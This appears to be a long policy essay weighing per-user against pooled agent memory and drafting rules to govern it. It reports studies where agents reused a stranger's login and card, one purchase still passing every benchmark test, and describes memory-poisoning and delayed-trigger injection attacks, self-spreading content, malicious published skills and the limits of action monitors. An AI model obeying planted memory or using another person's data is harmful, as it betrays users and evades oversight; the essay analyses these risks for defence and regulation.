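Letting customers take their agent's memory to a new provider would deal with this more directly. External memory is easy to move because most notes are text that another company's model can read. The analyst's firm could export its lessons and load them into a new agent, although scripts tied to the old provider's tools might need rewriting. Providers may resist, since easy export would remove much of their power to raise prices, but a right to export would not require them to share one customer's lessons with another.

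## How errors, attacks and private data spread through shared memory

If the analyst's agent writes a wrong note in her per-user memory, she gets a wrong report. If the same note enters a library that a million people's agents use, it can affect every user whose task brings it up. The safety case for confining memory to one user is that it limits how many people each mistake can hurt, though it doesn't prevent mistakes.

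The case for restricting pooled memory is strongest for harms that can't happen without sharing, such as one user's agent retrieving another user's password. Many other harms also arise in private memory, and these support a restriction only if sharing makes them worse. In some cases, a shared library may make them easier to find and fix.

### Lessons that are right for one user and wrong for the next

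In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve several people and mistake one person's instructions for general rules. In one example, a user asks for a count of last year's patients and explains that she means the past 12 months. The agent stores her definition. When a colleague asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent applies her definition and gives him the wrong number.

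The researchers wrote 34 such instructions by hand and paired each with up to three later tasks that it might disrupt. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers chose only tasks it could complete correctly without the other user's instruction in memory. In two hospital databases, the agent reused stored solutions to earlier questions. In a simulated Slack workspace, it could see earlier conversations with other users. The researchers also tested a filter that uses a language model to rewrite each record before storage, removing personal conventions.

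| Setting | Runs that another user's instruction changed | The same, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital database (MIMIC-III) | 60% | 41% |
| Hospital database (eICU) | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

These rates show that the agent had little ability to tell a local rule from a general one. They don't measure how often contamination happens in ordinary use, because the researchers picked pairs that were likely to clash.

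The filter worked well in Slack, where the records contained only conversation. In the hospital records, it removed a convention from the text but left it in the stored code, which the next agent copied. Conventions that shaped a whole procedure were the hardest to remove, and in MIMIC-III their contamination rate fell only from 44% to 41%. Many skills contain scripts, so a pooled skill could carry its first user's assumptions even after a filter has cleaned its instructions.

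Users would often see no sign that anything had gone wrong. Without the filter, 98% of the failures in eICU were wrong answers, and the other 2% were failures to answer. In MIMIC-III, whose more complicated structure made bad code more likely to crash, 59% were wrong answers.

This harm requires more than one user, but it can occur even among coworkers. Yang and colleagues considered an agent shared by a team or organisation. Its memory is deployment memory, which the proposed compromise would permit. Strangers probably share fewer conventions than coworkers do, so the harm might be worse when memory is pooled among strangers, but the experiments didn't compare the two.

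A milder version of this problem can affect a single user, because a rule they set for one dashboard may be wrong for another dashboard. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* describes a test of seven models in which details from one part of a user's life leaked into unrelated conversations. Sorting the user's memories into fixed domains reduced the leakage in six models, and letting the domains vary reduced it in all seven.

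### Planted entries

Attackers can also plant bad entries in memory. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PLANT, PERSIST, TRIGGER*, tested attacks that work in two stages. An agent first comes across hostile content, for instance on a web page, and stores some of it without immediate harm. Later, an innocent request from the user activates the stored content, and the agent leaks private data or acts on false information. A filter that checks only the later session's inputs may miss the attack.

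Li and colleagues built 1,896 test cases with simulated tools and ran them on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared hostile content in the conversation history, in memory and in reusable skills, and found that skills were the most vulnerable overall. Models that usually resisted an immediate attack could still carry out a delayed one. The researchers single out Gemini 3 Flash, which carried out more than half of the attacks under each of three strategies. These rates apply only to feasible attacks, because the tests excluded any that an agent couldn't complete even when the user asked for them directly. The researchers also reproduced the problem in OpenCode, a working agent program.

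Li and colleagues suggest that skills are harder to inspect because they hold more abstract information. It may also matter that an agent loads a skill to follow it, whereas it can weigh a stored fact against other evidence.

None of these attacks needed a second user, so the result alone doesn't justify treating pooled memory differently from private memory. But pooled libraries such as SkillClaw's consist of skills, the form of storage that did worst. A successful attack on a pool would also reach more people, which makes the pool a more valuable target.

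A large pool would not dilute a planted entry either, because agents retrieve only the entries that match a task. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment called AgentPoison, in which attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time although the planted entries made up less than 0.1% of the store. In another experiment it cites, an attacker with no direct access to the store got malicious records into memory just by sending the agent queries, as any customer of a pooled service can.

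Private memory doesn't stop hostile content from spreading, however. *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* (2026) describes simulations in which each person's assistant had a private memory and the assistants never communicated directly. Their users exchanged ordinary documents, and hostile content passed from a document into one assistant's memory, then into a new document and on to the next assistant. In larger simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, it reached 60% to 80% of the assistants. The researchers had tuned the attack to each model, and the main version worked only if assistants had access to an outside service, which a company can block. Still, a rule on pooled memory wouldn't close this route, because people would keep sending each other documents.

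### One user's data in another user's session

Pooled memory can also reveal one person's data to another. In MemLeak, an experiment with synthetic users covered in Lin and colleagues' survey, Mudgal and colleagues (2026) traced such leaks to searches of a common store that returned other users' entries. Any of three measures could block the leak: giving each user a separate partition, filtering entries by owner before retrieval, or checking each entry's owner before the agent reads it.

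In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) stored 763 past logins from 99 fictional users as notes in one shared store. For each task, an agent retrieved the five notes that matched best. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, these notes included another user's login, though a leak into an agent's input doesn't always lead to harm. Across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only a separate store for each user brought it to zero.

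Yet agents rarely used the wrong login. In the main tests, a DeepSeek model did so in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes stated the logins as facts about the current user.

Misuse became common when So and colleagues replaced the user's login with someone else's and worded it as the user's record. Each of seven models used the other person's login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed that person's account in 4 to 15. In one run, an agent bought earbuds with a stranger's saved card and still passed all nine of the benchmark's tests, because they checked whether the purchase went through but not whose account was used. The researchers designed this setup to be risky, so it doesn't measure how often such errors would occur in a real product.

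Naming the owner in each note cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1 in comparisons where only the names differed. A wrong name brought much of it back. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend naming owners as a second layer of protection behind access control.

A sensible pooled library wouldn't contain logins. ShareMem, for example, shares procedures and keeps preferences private. The danger is then in the sorting, because the system protects only what it recognises as private. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system from Microsoft in which a language model labels each memory private or public. The labels were right 96.0% of the time on a synthetic benchmark with 93 users. At that rate, a million memories would include 40,000 wrong labels. Some would be public facts kept private, which does little damage, but the rest would be private facts that anyone's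 agent could retrieve.

People also disagree about what is private. The leak tests in *Who Remembers What?* take each simulated user's privacy labels from a real person's survey answers, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another. A single rule for the fleet would misclassify some of these facts.

Per-user memory has privacy problems too, though they don't involve other customers. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), simulated users revealed more about themselves to agents with memory than to agents without it, and the gap generally grew over the sessions. Lin and colleagues explain that the agents mentioned or assumed personal details, which prompted replies that confirmed those details and added to the stored profile. In a pilot with eight people, the agent inferred more new personal attributes about every participant when its memory was on, although the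 researchers had told participants not to state any. A per-user-only rule would keep this information from other users' agents but not from the company that runs the service.

### Weaker refusals as experience builds up

Memory might also weaken an agent's safe behaviour even if no single entry is false or malicious. An early study, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), reported that agents refused fewer harmful requests after accumulating memories of earlier tasks. One possible reason is that refusals rarely count as completed tasks, so an agent that searches its past successes for precedents mostly finds requests it carried out.

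The models from 2025 are now old, and the later experiments in Lin and colleagues' survey concern related effects rather than refusals. In MemForm, agents behaved differently when researchers changed which experiences the agents kept, or the order in which the system condensed them, even when every experience was valid. In PASB, a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing the notes made the agent rely on the claim less. Both results make gradual drift plausible, but neither shows how much less often a current model would refuse after a year of use.

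This kind of drift can happen with only one user's memory, so it offers little support for restricting only pooled memory. Pooling could make the drift worse in some cases. Suppose a security tester has good reasons to ask for code that breaks into his own company's systems. If the agent's successes on those requests go into a shared library, the agent might become more likely to help a stranger who has no such reasons.

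A shared library is, however, much easier to test for drift. A company could give an agent 100 harmful requests each night with the current library loaded, and block the release if the agent refused fewer than before. Doing this for a million private memories would take 100 million requests a night. Testing a random sample of 1,000 would take only 100,000 requests and would estimate the share that had drifted to within about 3 percentage points, but it wouldn't identify most of the users affected.

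### One library that people can inspect, or millions that they can't

The best argument against confinement is that companies can maintain one shared library far better than a million private ones. They can test each version, sign it digitally so that agents reject altered copies, monitor the results and return everyone to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Private memories change separately, and privacy rightly limits who may look at them. ThoughtSpot's administrators, for example, can't view users' personal memories.

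| | One pooled library | Many private memories |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Anyone whose task brings up the bad entry | One user per entry, but the same mistake can arise in many memories |
| Detectability | Failures from many users point to the same entry, and reviewers can read it | Each user sees only their own failures, and staff often can't look |
| Speed of repair | One correction can serve everyone | Each user has to notice and correct the entry, unless the company can search every memory |

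Software can check private memories without showing them to anyone, so privacy only partly limits inspection. A company could load each memory, run a set of tests and report only the scores. But automatic tests catch only the problems their designers thought to look for, and a person reading a skill might notice others.

Central testing could miss a planted entry that does nothing until a particular request arrives. SkillClaw's overnight validation, for example, uses tasks from the day's sessions, which might not include that request. Releasing each version to 1% of users first would limit the damage from faults that appear quickly, but a dormant entry could pass that stage too.

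Repairing a shared memory also takes more than deleting the bad entry. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Shang and colleagues (2026), in which an agent developed new skills from its experience with old ones. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, because later skills had inherited their faults. Removing every skill derived from them too recovered more of it, but not all. A pooled library therefore needs a record of which sessions and skills each lesson came from. Without one, the company may have to restore a whole earlier version and lose the good lessons added since.

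Corrections can also take time to reach every agent. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of one agent updating a customer's shipping address while another keeps using the old one.

Honoring a request to delete personal data can also erase many other memories. Lin and colleagues' LinEra system deletes a source and every memory that depends on it. Deleting 1% of conversation turns erased 73.0% of memories when a model had written them from whole sessions, but 3.8% when it had written them from four turns at a time. A pooled skill might draw on hundreds of customers' sessions, so under a rule this strict, one customer's request could remove a skill that everyone uses.

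Users can't rely on deletion in private memory either. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited five commercial agents, with 732 conversations each. It reports that complete deletion greatly reduced leaks, but all five agents still revealed something afterwards. According to a different study also called *MemLeak* (2026), one reason is that a fact about a user can survive in a stored image or in conclusions the agent drew from the fact, even after the system has deleted the text.

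### When each approach does less harm

A simple calculation shows how reach and speed of repair trade off. Suppose that a mistake could enter either a pooled library or users' private memories, and that it does the same harm each day to each person it affects. Pooling then does less harm if:

a × R × T_pool < k × T_private

Here a is the chance that the bad entry gets past central review, R is the number of people it would then affect, and T_pool is the number of days before the company removes it. For private memory, k is the number of users whose memories would have acquired the same entry anyway, and T_private is how long it would stay there.

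The number k may be well above one, because private memories don't fail independently. Every agent in the fleet runs the same frozen model, so many may draw the same wrong conclusion from the same confusing error message. A hostile web page could also plant an entry in the memory of every agent that visits it.

Suppose a bad entry lasts 200 days in a private memory but would affect 10,000 people if it were in a shared pool. The table shows the largest share of bad entries that central review could let through before pooling became more harmful than private memory.

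| Users who would have had the entry privately | If the company removes it from the pool in 1 day | If removal takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 100% | 2% |

If 100 agents would make the same mistake on their own, and the company can correct it within a day, pooling does less harm even without review. The wrong port number in the Slack case is probably a mistake of this kind. If only one agent would have acquired the entry, and it stays hidden for 100 days, review has to stop all but one in 5,000 such entries for pooling to do less harm. An attack aimed at the library and designed to stay dormant would be closer to this case.

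The calculation assumes that harm stops when the company removes the entry. That is reasonable for a bad file name, but nobody can take back a disclosed medical record, and a payment from the wrong account may be hard to reverse. For such harms, fixing the entry quickly helps much less, so it matters more to limit how many users it affects. The calculation also counts only total harm, but a fault that hits 10,000 users on the same day could be worse than 10,000 separate faults over a year, particularly if those users all work in hospitals or banks.

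Companies could measure most of these quantities by placing harmless but recognisable false lessons in a pooled library and in volunteers' private memories, then recording how many got through, how many sessions used them and how long they lasted. GitHub's test with planted memories was a limited version of this, covering only facts that an agent could check against code. A more demanding test would include general procedures and let testers adapt their entries to the review process, as real attackers would.

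Measuring the number of shared mistakes, k, would require a different study. Researchers could give many agents separate memories and similar work, then count how often the same false lesson appeared in more than one memory. If most false lessons appeared in many memories, confinement would offer much less protection than its supporters expect. If most were unique to one user, a pool would need very strict review to be as safe as confinement.

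Researchers could measure drift by giving agents with private memory and agents with pooled memory the same harmful requests after one month, six months and a year of normal work. If both groups refused less often over time, a rule based on who shares the memory would miss the problem, and periodic safety tests would address it more directly.

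## How a rule could define permitted and restricted memory

A law or treaty that permits per-user memory and restricts pooled memory would need wording that lets a company tell which of its memory stores it may keep. Published proposals for limiting self-improving AI offer little help, because they mostly deal with AI systems that train or design other AI systems. None of the proposals below separates memory that serves one user from memory that serves everyone.

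### What existing proposals would cover

The broadest wording is in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statement says that an AI must not "copy or improve itself" unless people have explicitly approved the step and helped with it.

The literal wording covers external memory, because an agent that writes down a lesson and does better next month has improved itself in the ordinary sense. SkillClaw would break the rule, since nobody approves its edits, but so would a private assistant that notes where the analyst keeps her reports without her approval. A user who tells ThoughtSpot's Spotter to remember that she prefers tables has at least given her approval. The wording therefore distinguishes memory by whether someone approved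 it, regardless of how many people share it. The scientists probably weren't thinking of notes, though. In the next sentence, they explain that the red line includes exact copies of a system and new systems of similar or greater ability.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, sets the condition that no AIs improve other AIs. When a reader objected that this condition would be too unpopular, the authors replied that it applies only to "found systems", AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation, and not to code that people write. Another reader asked whether the condition would still cover ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI, because optimisation produces their weights.

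How the condition applies to memory depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the set of weights, writing notes doesn't change it. If it is the whole agent, then a language model that rewrites a skill library for other agents is an AI improving AIs. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a later document, contains a similar condition and includes a ban on automated AI research in its list of policies, but it doesn't mention memory.

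The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting progress towards superintelligence, has published a more technical proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. An agent with a frozen model uses no training operations however many lessons it stores, so these limits wouldn't affect it. Inspectors would check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones, and a nightly library update involves running an existing one.

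The proposal would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable, which might include work on better memory methods. Scher and colleagues argue that better algorithms would keep raising capabilities if governments limited only computing power. The same reasoning applies to a library that raises an agent's scores without training. Scher and colleagues accept that an invention that made much better use of computing power after training would put the agreement at risk.

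The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, includes self-improvement in its definition of superintelligence. To qualify, an AI must potentially be able to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could let it escape human control. It must also work autonomously for long periods and match or exceed people at most tasks. A growing memory might count as enhancing functions, but today's note-keeping agents probably would not meet the whole definition.

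The definition has limited effect because the main duties in the U.S. Senate bill depend on how much computation was used to train a system. A developer whose system took more than 10²⁶ operations to train would have to join a government testing programme before releasing it, or pay at least $1 million a day. Officials could ask for the system's code, weights and details of its "other aspects", which seems broad enough to let them inspect a shared library of pooled memory, though the bill doesn't restrict such memory. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026.

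A newer House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, is about AI systems that do AI research. According to the announcement from Rep. George Whitesides's office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, federal evaluators could ask developers how much of their development work AI now does, including work that no person reviews. An agent that learns where a firm keeps its reports isn't doing AI research. The program that edits SkillClaw's library is harder to classify, because it changes how deployed agents behave and nobody checks its work.

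Non-government definitions have similar gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI improving its own architecture, training process or underlying code, then using the better version to improve further. Plain-text notes fall outside this definition, but a script stored in a skill might count as underlying code.

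The forum post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* comes closest to discussing notes. It proposes restricting AI systems that can improve themselves in response to feedback, because a person who has to make the improvements can apply judgement. It considers a language model with memory a hard case. An agent that reviews its own failures and stores lessons seems to fit the description equally well whether it serves one person or a million.

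These rules are hard to write partly because self-improvement is hard to define. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with putting them into practice. One participant said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that motivated it. Rules on memory face the same trade-off. An inspector could easily check a limit of 1,000 users per library, but the number is only loosely related to danger. A limit on lessons that make a fleet much more capable would address the risk more directly, but compliance would be much harder to measure.

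### Local and global changes to medical software

The closest precedent comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before companies can sell them. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA said that the AI software it had cleared was typically "locked", and that changes beyond the original authorisation would probably need another review. Software that kept learning after sale might respond to the same input with a different output from the one the agency had cleared. The National Law Review describes this self-modification as the FDA's main challenge in regulating such software.

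The FDA's solution was the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a company describes future changes before making them. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a plan must contain a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission if it follows the plan exactly. Any other significant change still needs a new submission.

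These plans can cover both global changes, which go to every device, and local changes, which adapt the software to one site or patient. For AI agents, a global change would resemble an update to a pooled library. A local change would resemble deployment memory if it applied to one site and per-user memory if it applied to one patient.

The FDA's reasons for distinguishing local from global changes differ from those of people who worry about self-improving AI. Announcing its draft guidance in 2023, the FDA said the approach would get improvements to doctors and patients faster and allow more personalised medicine. It mentioned local changes because it wanted to permit them, and there is no sign that it considered global changes too dangerous to allow.

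The FDA lets a company include both local and global changes in a plan, and both need authorisation. The precedent shows that a regulator can tell the two apart, but it offers little support for treating them as differently as the proposed compromise would. The FDA is stricter than the compromise in one respect, because even a change for a single patient needs an authorised plan.

Local changes may also be harder to track, since each hospital could end up with different software. According to RAPS (2024), a professional society for people who work in regulation, the FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024, has a new section on version control.

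The medical approach requires a changed device to stay within its intended use, such as detecting a particular disease on a scan. This requirement would be difficult to copy for agents, because an office agent's intended use might be "help with work on a computer", which rules out almost nothing. A similar rule for agents would need to list what they may not learn from updates, such as how to break into computer systems.

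### Four ways to write the line

A rule could compare the people who use a memory with the people it came from:

> An agent may use a stored lesson only when serving the person whose sessions produced it, or others in the same repository, team or customer organisation.

The last part is there because the simplest version of this test doesn't work. Let W be the set of users whose sessions went into a memory, and R the set of users whose agents read it. The simplest test would require every reader to be a writer:

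R ⊆ W

In the SkillClaw experiment, all eight simulated users supplied sessions and all eight used the library, so the library would pass the test. A library built from a million users' sessions would pass too, although the rule is meant to restrict it. A developer who joined a project yesterday would fail, because none of the project's stored facts came from her sessions. Applying the test to each lesson wouldn't fully solve this, because a single skill can draw on everyone's sessions.

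The draft instead requires readers and writers to belong to the same group, D:

W ∪ R ⊆ D

D can be one user or one deployment. If the definition of a deployment let a company describe all its customers as one team, the rule would restrict nothing. A deployment should therefore be a group that exists for some reason other than sharing an agent's memory, such as a common employer or a common codebase.

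A simpler approach is to limit how many people a memory can serve:

> No operator may let a stored memory, or lessons copied from it, serve more than 1,000 users.

A cap on the number of users in each pool limits how many people a bad lesson can reach, and an inspector could check it by counting accounts. Users might also lose less than expected. On the learning curve assumed in the earlier worked example, a pool of 1,000 users achieves about 80% of the error reduction of a pool of a million. A company with a million users could therefore run 1,000 separate pools and keep most of the benefit, but it would have 1,000 libraries to test and repair.

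If the rule counted running agents instead of users, a low cap would penalise a developer for working quickly with dozens of agents that all read her own notes. But a cap on users would allow a company to run thousands of agents through one account.

A third approach would look at what the notes contain:

> Memory shared between users may contain preferences and facts about a particular setting, but not general procedures for carrying out tasks.

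The argument for this wording is that general procedures could make a whole fleet more capable, while a fact about one firm's folders could not. But Hu and colleagues found that sharing procedures raised agents' scores and that sharing preferences as well lowered them. The rule would therefore forbid sharing procedures, which helped users, and allow sharing preferences, which served them worst. It would also allow sharing the content most likely to be private.

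Facts and procedures are hard to separate as well. In GitHub's example, a project's version number must match in three files. That is a fact about the project, but an agent can also use it as an instruction to update all three files together. Companies would have an incentive to write procedures as facts wherever they could.

The remaining approach would allow pooling but control how it happens:

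> No one may release lessons from one customer's sessions to another customer's agents until the lessons have passed published safety tests and a named person has approved them.

This rule is close to the IDAIS wording on human approval, except that it doesn't restrict private memory. SkillClaw wouldn't meet it, because its tests measure task performance instead of safety and no person makes the final decision. If the safety tests were weak, or if reviewers approved everything, the rule would add paperwork but little protection.

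The table applies the four drafts to an assistant that remembers one person's preferences, to facts that agents share about a code repository, and to a skill library that a company sends to all its users every night.

| Draft rule | One person's preferences | A repository's shared facts | A skill library sent to all users nightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group of readers and writers | Permitted | Permitted | Restricted |
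| Cap of 1,000 users | Permitted | Permitted, unless the memory serves more than 1,000 people | Restricted, unless the product has 1,000 users or fewer |
| No shared general procedures | Permitted | Permitted | Restricted, apart from any preferences and local facts in it |
| Testing and approval | Permitted without approval | Permitted without approval if everyone belongs to one customer | Permitted after testing and approval |

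All four permit the assistant. The repository is harder to classify when the people who share it have little else in common, as in an open-source project with volunteers and contributors from dozens of companies. The draft on readers and writers permits their shared memory because it names repositories, but would restrict it if it named only employers. A popular project could exceed the cap even if its stored facts were trivial.

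The approval draft works worst for open-source projects. Contributors from different companies count as different customers, so a person would have to approve each new fact, even a note about log-file names. Exempting facts that an agent can check against the code would solve most of this problem.

Each draft would leave the company with different options for the nightly library. If readers and writers had to belong to the same group, the company would have to split the library by customer. Under the cap, it could split its users at random into pools of 1,000. The content rule would make it remove the procedures, leaving items like the port number in the Slack case, which is useless to anyone whose system is set up differently. Under the approval rule, it could keep the whole library, but updates would come out more slowly.

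The drafts can also be combined. A law could use the first to decide which memory needs no permission, and require testing and approval for lessons that cross the boundary. Deployment memory would then need no paperwork, and pooled memory would still be possible.

### Banning pooled updates or approving them

A ban on pooling is easier to enforce than an approval system. An inspector would only need to find out whether lessons had passed from one customer to another, while approval requires officials who can judge whether a test was any good. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That description fits a ban on pooling, which doesn't depend on anyone understanding the library.

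Approval, however, would preserve more of the benefit. A company could file a plan like those the FDA accepts. It might commit to limiting updates to office software and file handling, excluding network intrusion, testing each release on a fixed set of harmful requests, and having a named employee read every edit. As with medical devices, the company would assess the edits together as well as individually, because ten edits that each help an agent work a little longer without supervision might add up to something a reviewer would have refused as a single change.

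Waiting for approval would delay useful fixes. If a company released updates weekly, a corrected port number might not reach users for several days. The rule should therefore let companies remove a bad entry immediately and require approval only for additions and revisions. For work that changes slowly, a delay of a week or a month would probably do little harm, since the frozen libraries that Liu and colleagues tested also raised agents' scores.

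Patel suggests that if governments want to evaluate AI companies, "monthly or quarterly risk inspections" would make more sense than approval before release. He points out that many proposals for regulating AI assume that a company trains a model, tests it and then deploys it. If a model's weights changed every day as it learned from millions of sessions, no single moment would separate training from deployment.

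He also thinks it would be a mistake to commit to a regulatory system now. Nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, let alone ten, and rules written today could entrench an outdated approach to the threats. He still sees risks in learning from users. He knows of little research on keeping a model well behaved while its weights change constantly, and he asks how a company could stop users from planting hidden malicious behaviour in a model that learns from all of them.

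Pooled notes would be easier to inspect than the daily weight changes that Patel has in mind. Because the model is frozen, testing it before release still makes sense, and an inspector can read the notes added to the library since then. Patel expects AIs that learn from different experiences to become less alike. Private memories would then be harder to inspect than a single library shared by everyone, because results for one agent would reveal less about the next.

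Inspections alone would leave long gaps, though. A library that changes nightly goes through about 30 versions between monthly inspections and about 90 between quarterly ones. Even if inspectors caught every bad entry, one added at a random time would remain in the library for an average of 15 days before a monthly inspection, or 45 days before a quarterly one.

The earlier example of a bad entry can show how much this matters. It would affect 10,000 people in a pool, or last 200 days in a private memory. With monthly inspections and no review before release, pooling would do less harm only if more than 750 users would have picked up the same entry privately:

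10,000 × 15 / 200 = 750

With quarterly inspections, the figure would be 2,250. With monthly inspections and a review before release that stopped 99% of bad entries, it would be about 8. Inspections therefore work much better as a check on that review than as a replacement for it.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should set conservative limits before an AI system becomes dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when that will happen. Once a dangerous system exists, governments must control how people run it, as well as training, and this requires much more invasive measures. Delay also gives AI chips time to spread and countries time to build secret facilities.

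Scher and colleagues are writing about training. Their argument is weaker for notes in that a company can delete a library overnight if a pooled lesson turns out to be harmful, and the underlying model will be the same as before. But it is stronger in that memory improves agents while they run, which is where Scher and colleagues expect control to be hardest. A library is also easy to copy, so deleting the original may not be enough once users or rivals have their own copies.

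A law can set early limits and gather information at the same time. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by a MIRI researcher, calls the Senate bill an exciting step, partly because it would help the government follow a fast-changing field. Under the bill, officials would have to update their plan for regulating AI every year, and the testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But changing the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take a joint resolution of Congress. If agents came to improve mainly through memory, a rule based on training could stay in force long after it had stopped covering the most important changes.

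Patel's objection is a good reason not to write a rule around today's technology. A ban that mentioned only notes would become irrelevant if companies moved their users' lessons into weights, while a rule requiring approval for any update that carries lessons between customers would still apply. The objection is a weaker argument against having any rule at all, because companies can already pool lessons. Duties such as keeping old versions and recording each lesson's source would also be useful under almost any later system.

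For pooled notes as they exist now, requiring approval seems better justified than a ban. The measured gains are small, no experiment has shown that notes make a system better at improving itself, and people can read the notes they are approving. That judgement could change, so an approval rule should set out in advance what would stop further updates. Before each release, a company could test its agent on a set of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a test network, once with the new library of notes and once with an empty one. If the library raised the success rate by more than a set amount, the company would have to withhold it until regulators had investigated.

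## What a ban on pooled memory would miss or catch by mistake

A rule that keeps stored lessons within one user or one deployment works well in simple cases. It works less well for research agents inside an AI company, skills that users publish themselves, models retrained on customers' sessions, and shared lessons that hardly anyone would want to block.

### Thousands of agents in one deployment

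A single deployment can contain a whole fleet of agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They all work for one employer, so the rule would permit a library shared among them as deployment memory. A cap of 1,000 users might not prevent this sharing either, because a research group of 300 people could run all 30,000 agents. Yet if 10,000 small firms ran three agents each, the rule would forbid those firms to share even a tip about file names.

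Anthropic's agents also do the work that most worries people who fear self-improving AI. The company said that by August, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people still control the research.

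These findings show why an exemption for a company's own agents matters, though they aren't evidence that shared notes caused the acceleration, since better models and tools could explain it. If a lesson about training experiments helps Anthropic build a better model, it affects everyone who later uses that model, even though no customer's agent ever reads the lesson. Sharing also helped most in the experiment where agents rewrote their own code, which is closer to laboratory research than to filing reports.

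Supporters of the rule could narrow the exemption:

> The exemption for a single deployment does not cover memory that agents use to develop or train general-purpose AI models.

This wording would cover Anthropic's research platform but not a retailer that trains a small model to forecast sales. It would also cover safety research. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety, or about 12% counting only research that AI carried out. An exemption for safety research would be open to dispute, because some research advances both safety and capability. When computing power advanced both equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A company seeking an exemption would have a reason to count it as safety work.

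Requiring approval instead of banning the memory would also be difficult at this scale. If each of the 30,000 agents wrote one lesson a day and each reviewer could read 200, the company would need 150 reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Software would therefore have to choose which lessons people read. Anthropic already monitors its agents in a similar way. One monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most urgent. Anthropic says its monitoring is designed to catch both immediate threats and problems that develop gradually across several agents. But a lesson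 that makes research faster might contain no step that looks dangerous.

### Skills that users publish themselves

Users can also pool lessons without any company collecting their sessions. OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant that Ma and colleagues used in their experiment, has a public registry called ClawHub where users share skills. According to *ClawHub*, a guide to the registry, anyone whose GitHub account is at least 14 days old can publish there, under a licence that lets others reuse the work freely. Tuychiev (2026), in *16 Best OpenClaw Skills for Your AI Agents*, counted more than 13,700 skills in March and listed "self-improving-agent" among the most downloaded.

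The analyst could ask her agent to turn its report-saving routine into a skill, then publish it for strangers to install. This would spread a lesson from her sessions to other people's agents, which the rule is meant to prevent. But the draft rule covers only lessons that came from sessions, so it wouldn't apply if she had written the same skill by hand. Since the two files could be identical, nobody could tell from the text whether the rule applied.

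It is also unclear who the rule should apply to. Applying it to publishers would mean tracing thousands of individuals, many of them hobbyists, and proving where each skill came from. If it applied to OpenClaw's developers, they could remove the ability to install skills, but users could put it back because the program is open source. Removing it would also block skills that people wrote by hand.

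The hub is the most practical target for rules because it already controls what it distributes. It took on more of this work after attacks in early 2026. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 harmful skills that researchers found on ClawHub and GitHub in under a week. The skills imitated useful programs, such as cryptocurrency trading tools, and came with instructions that tricked people into installing malware. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that one publisher had put the same malicious code into most of its skills. ClawHub then partnered with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to screen what people published.

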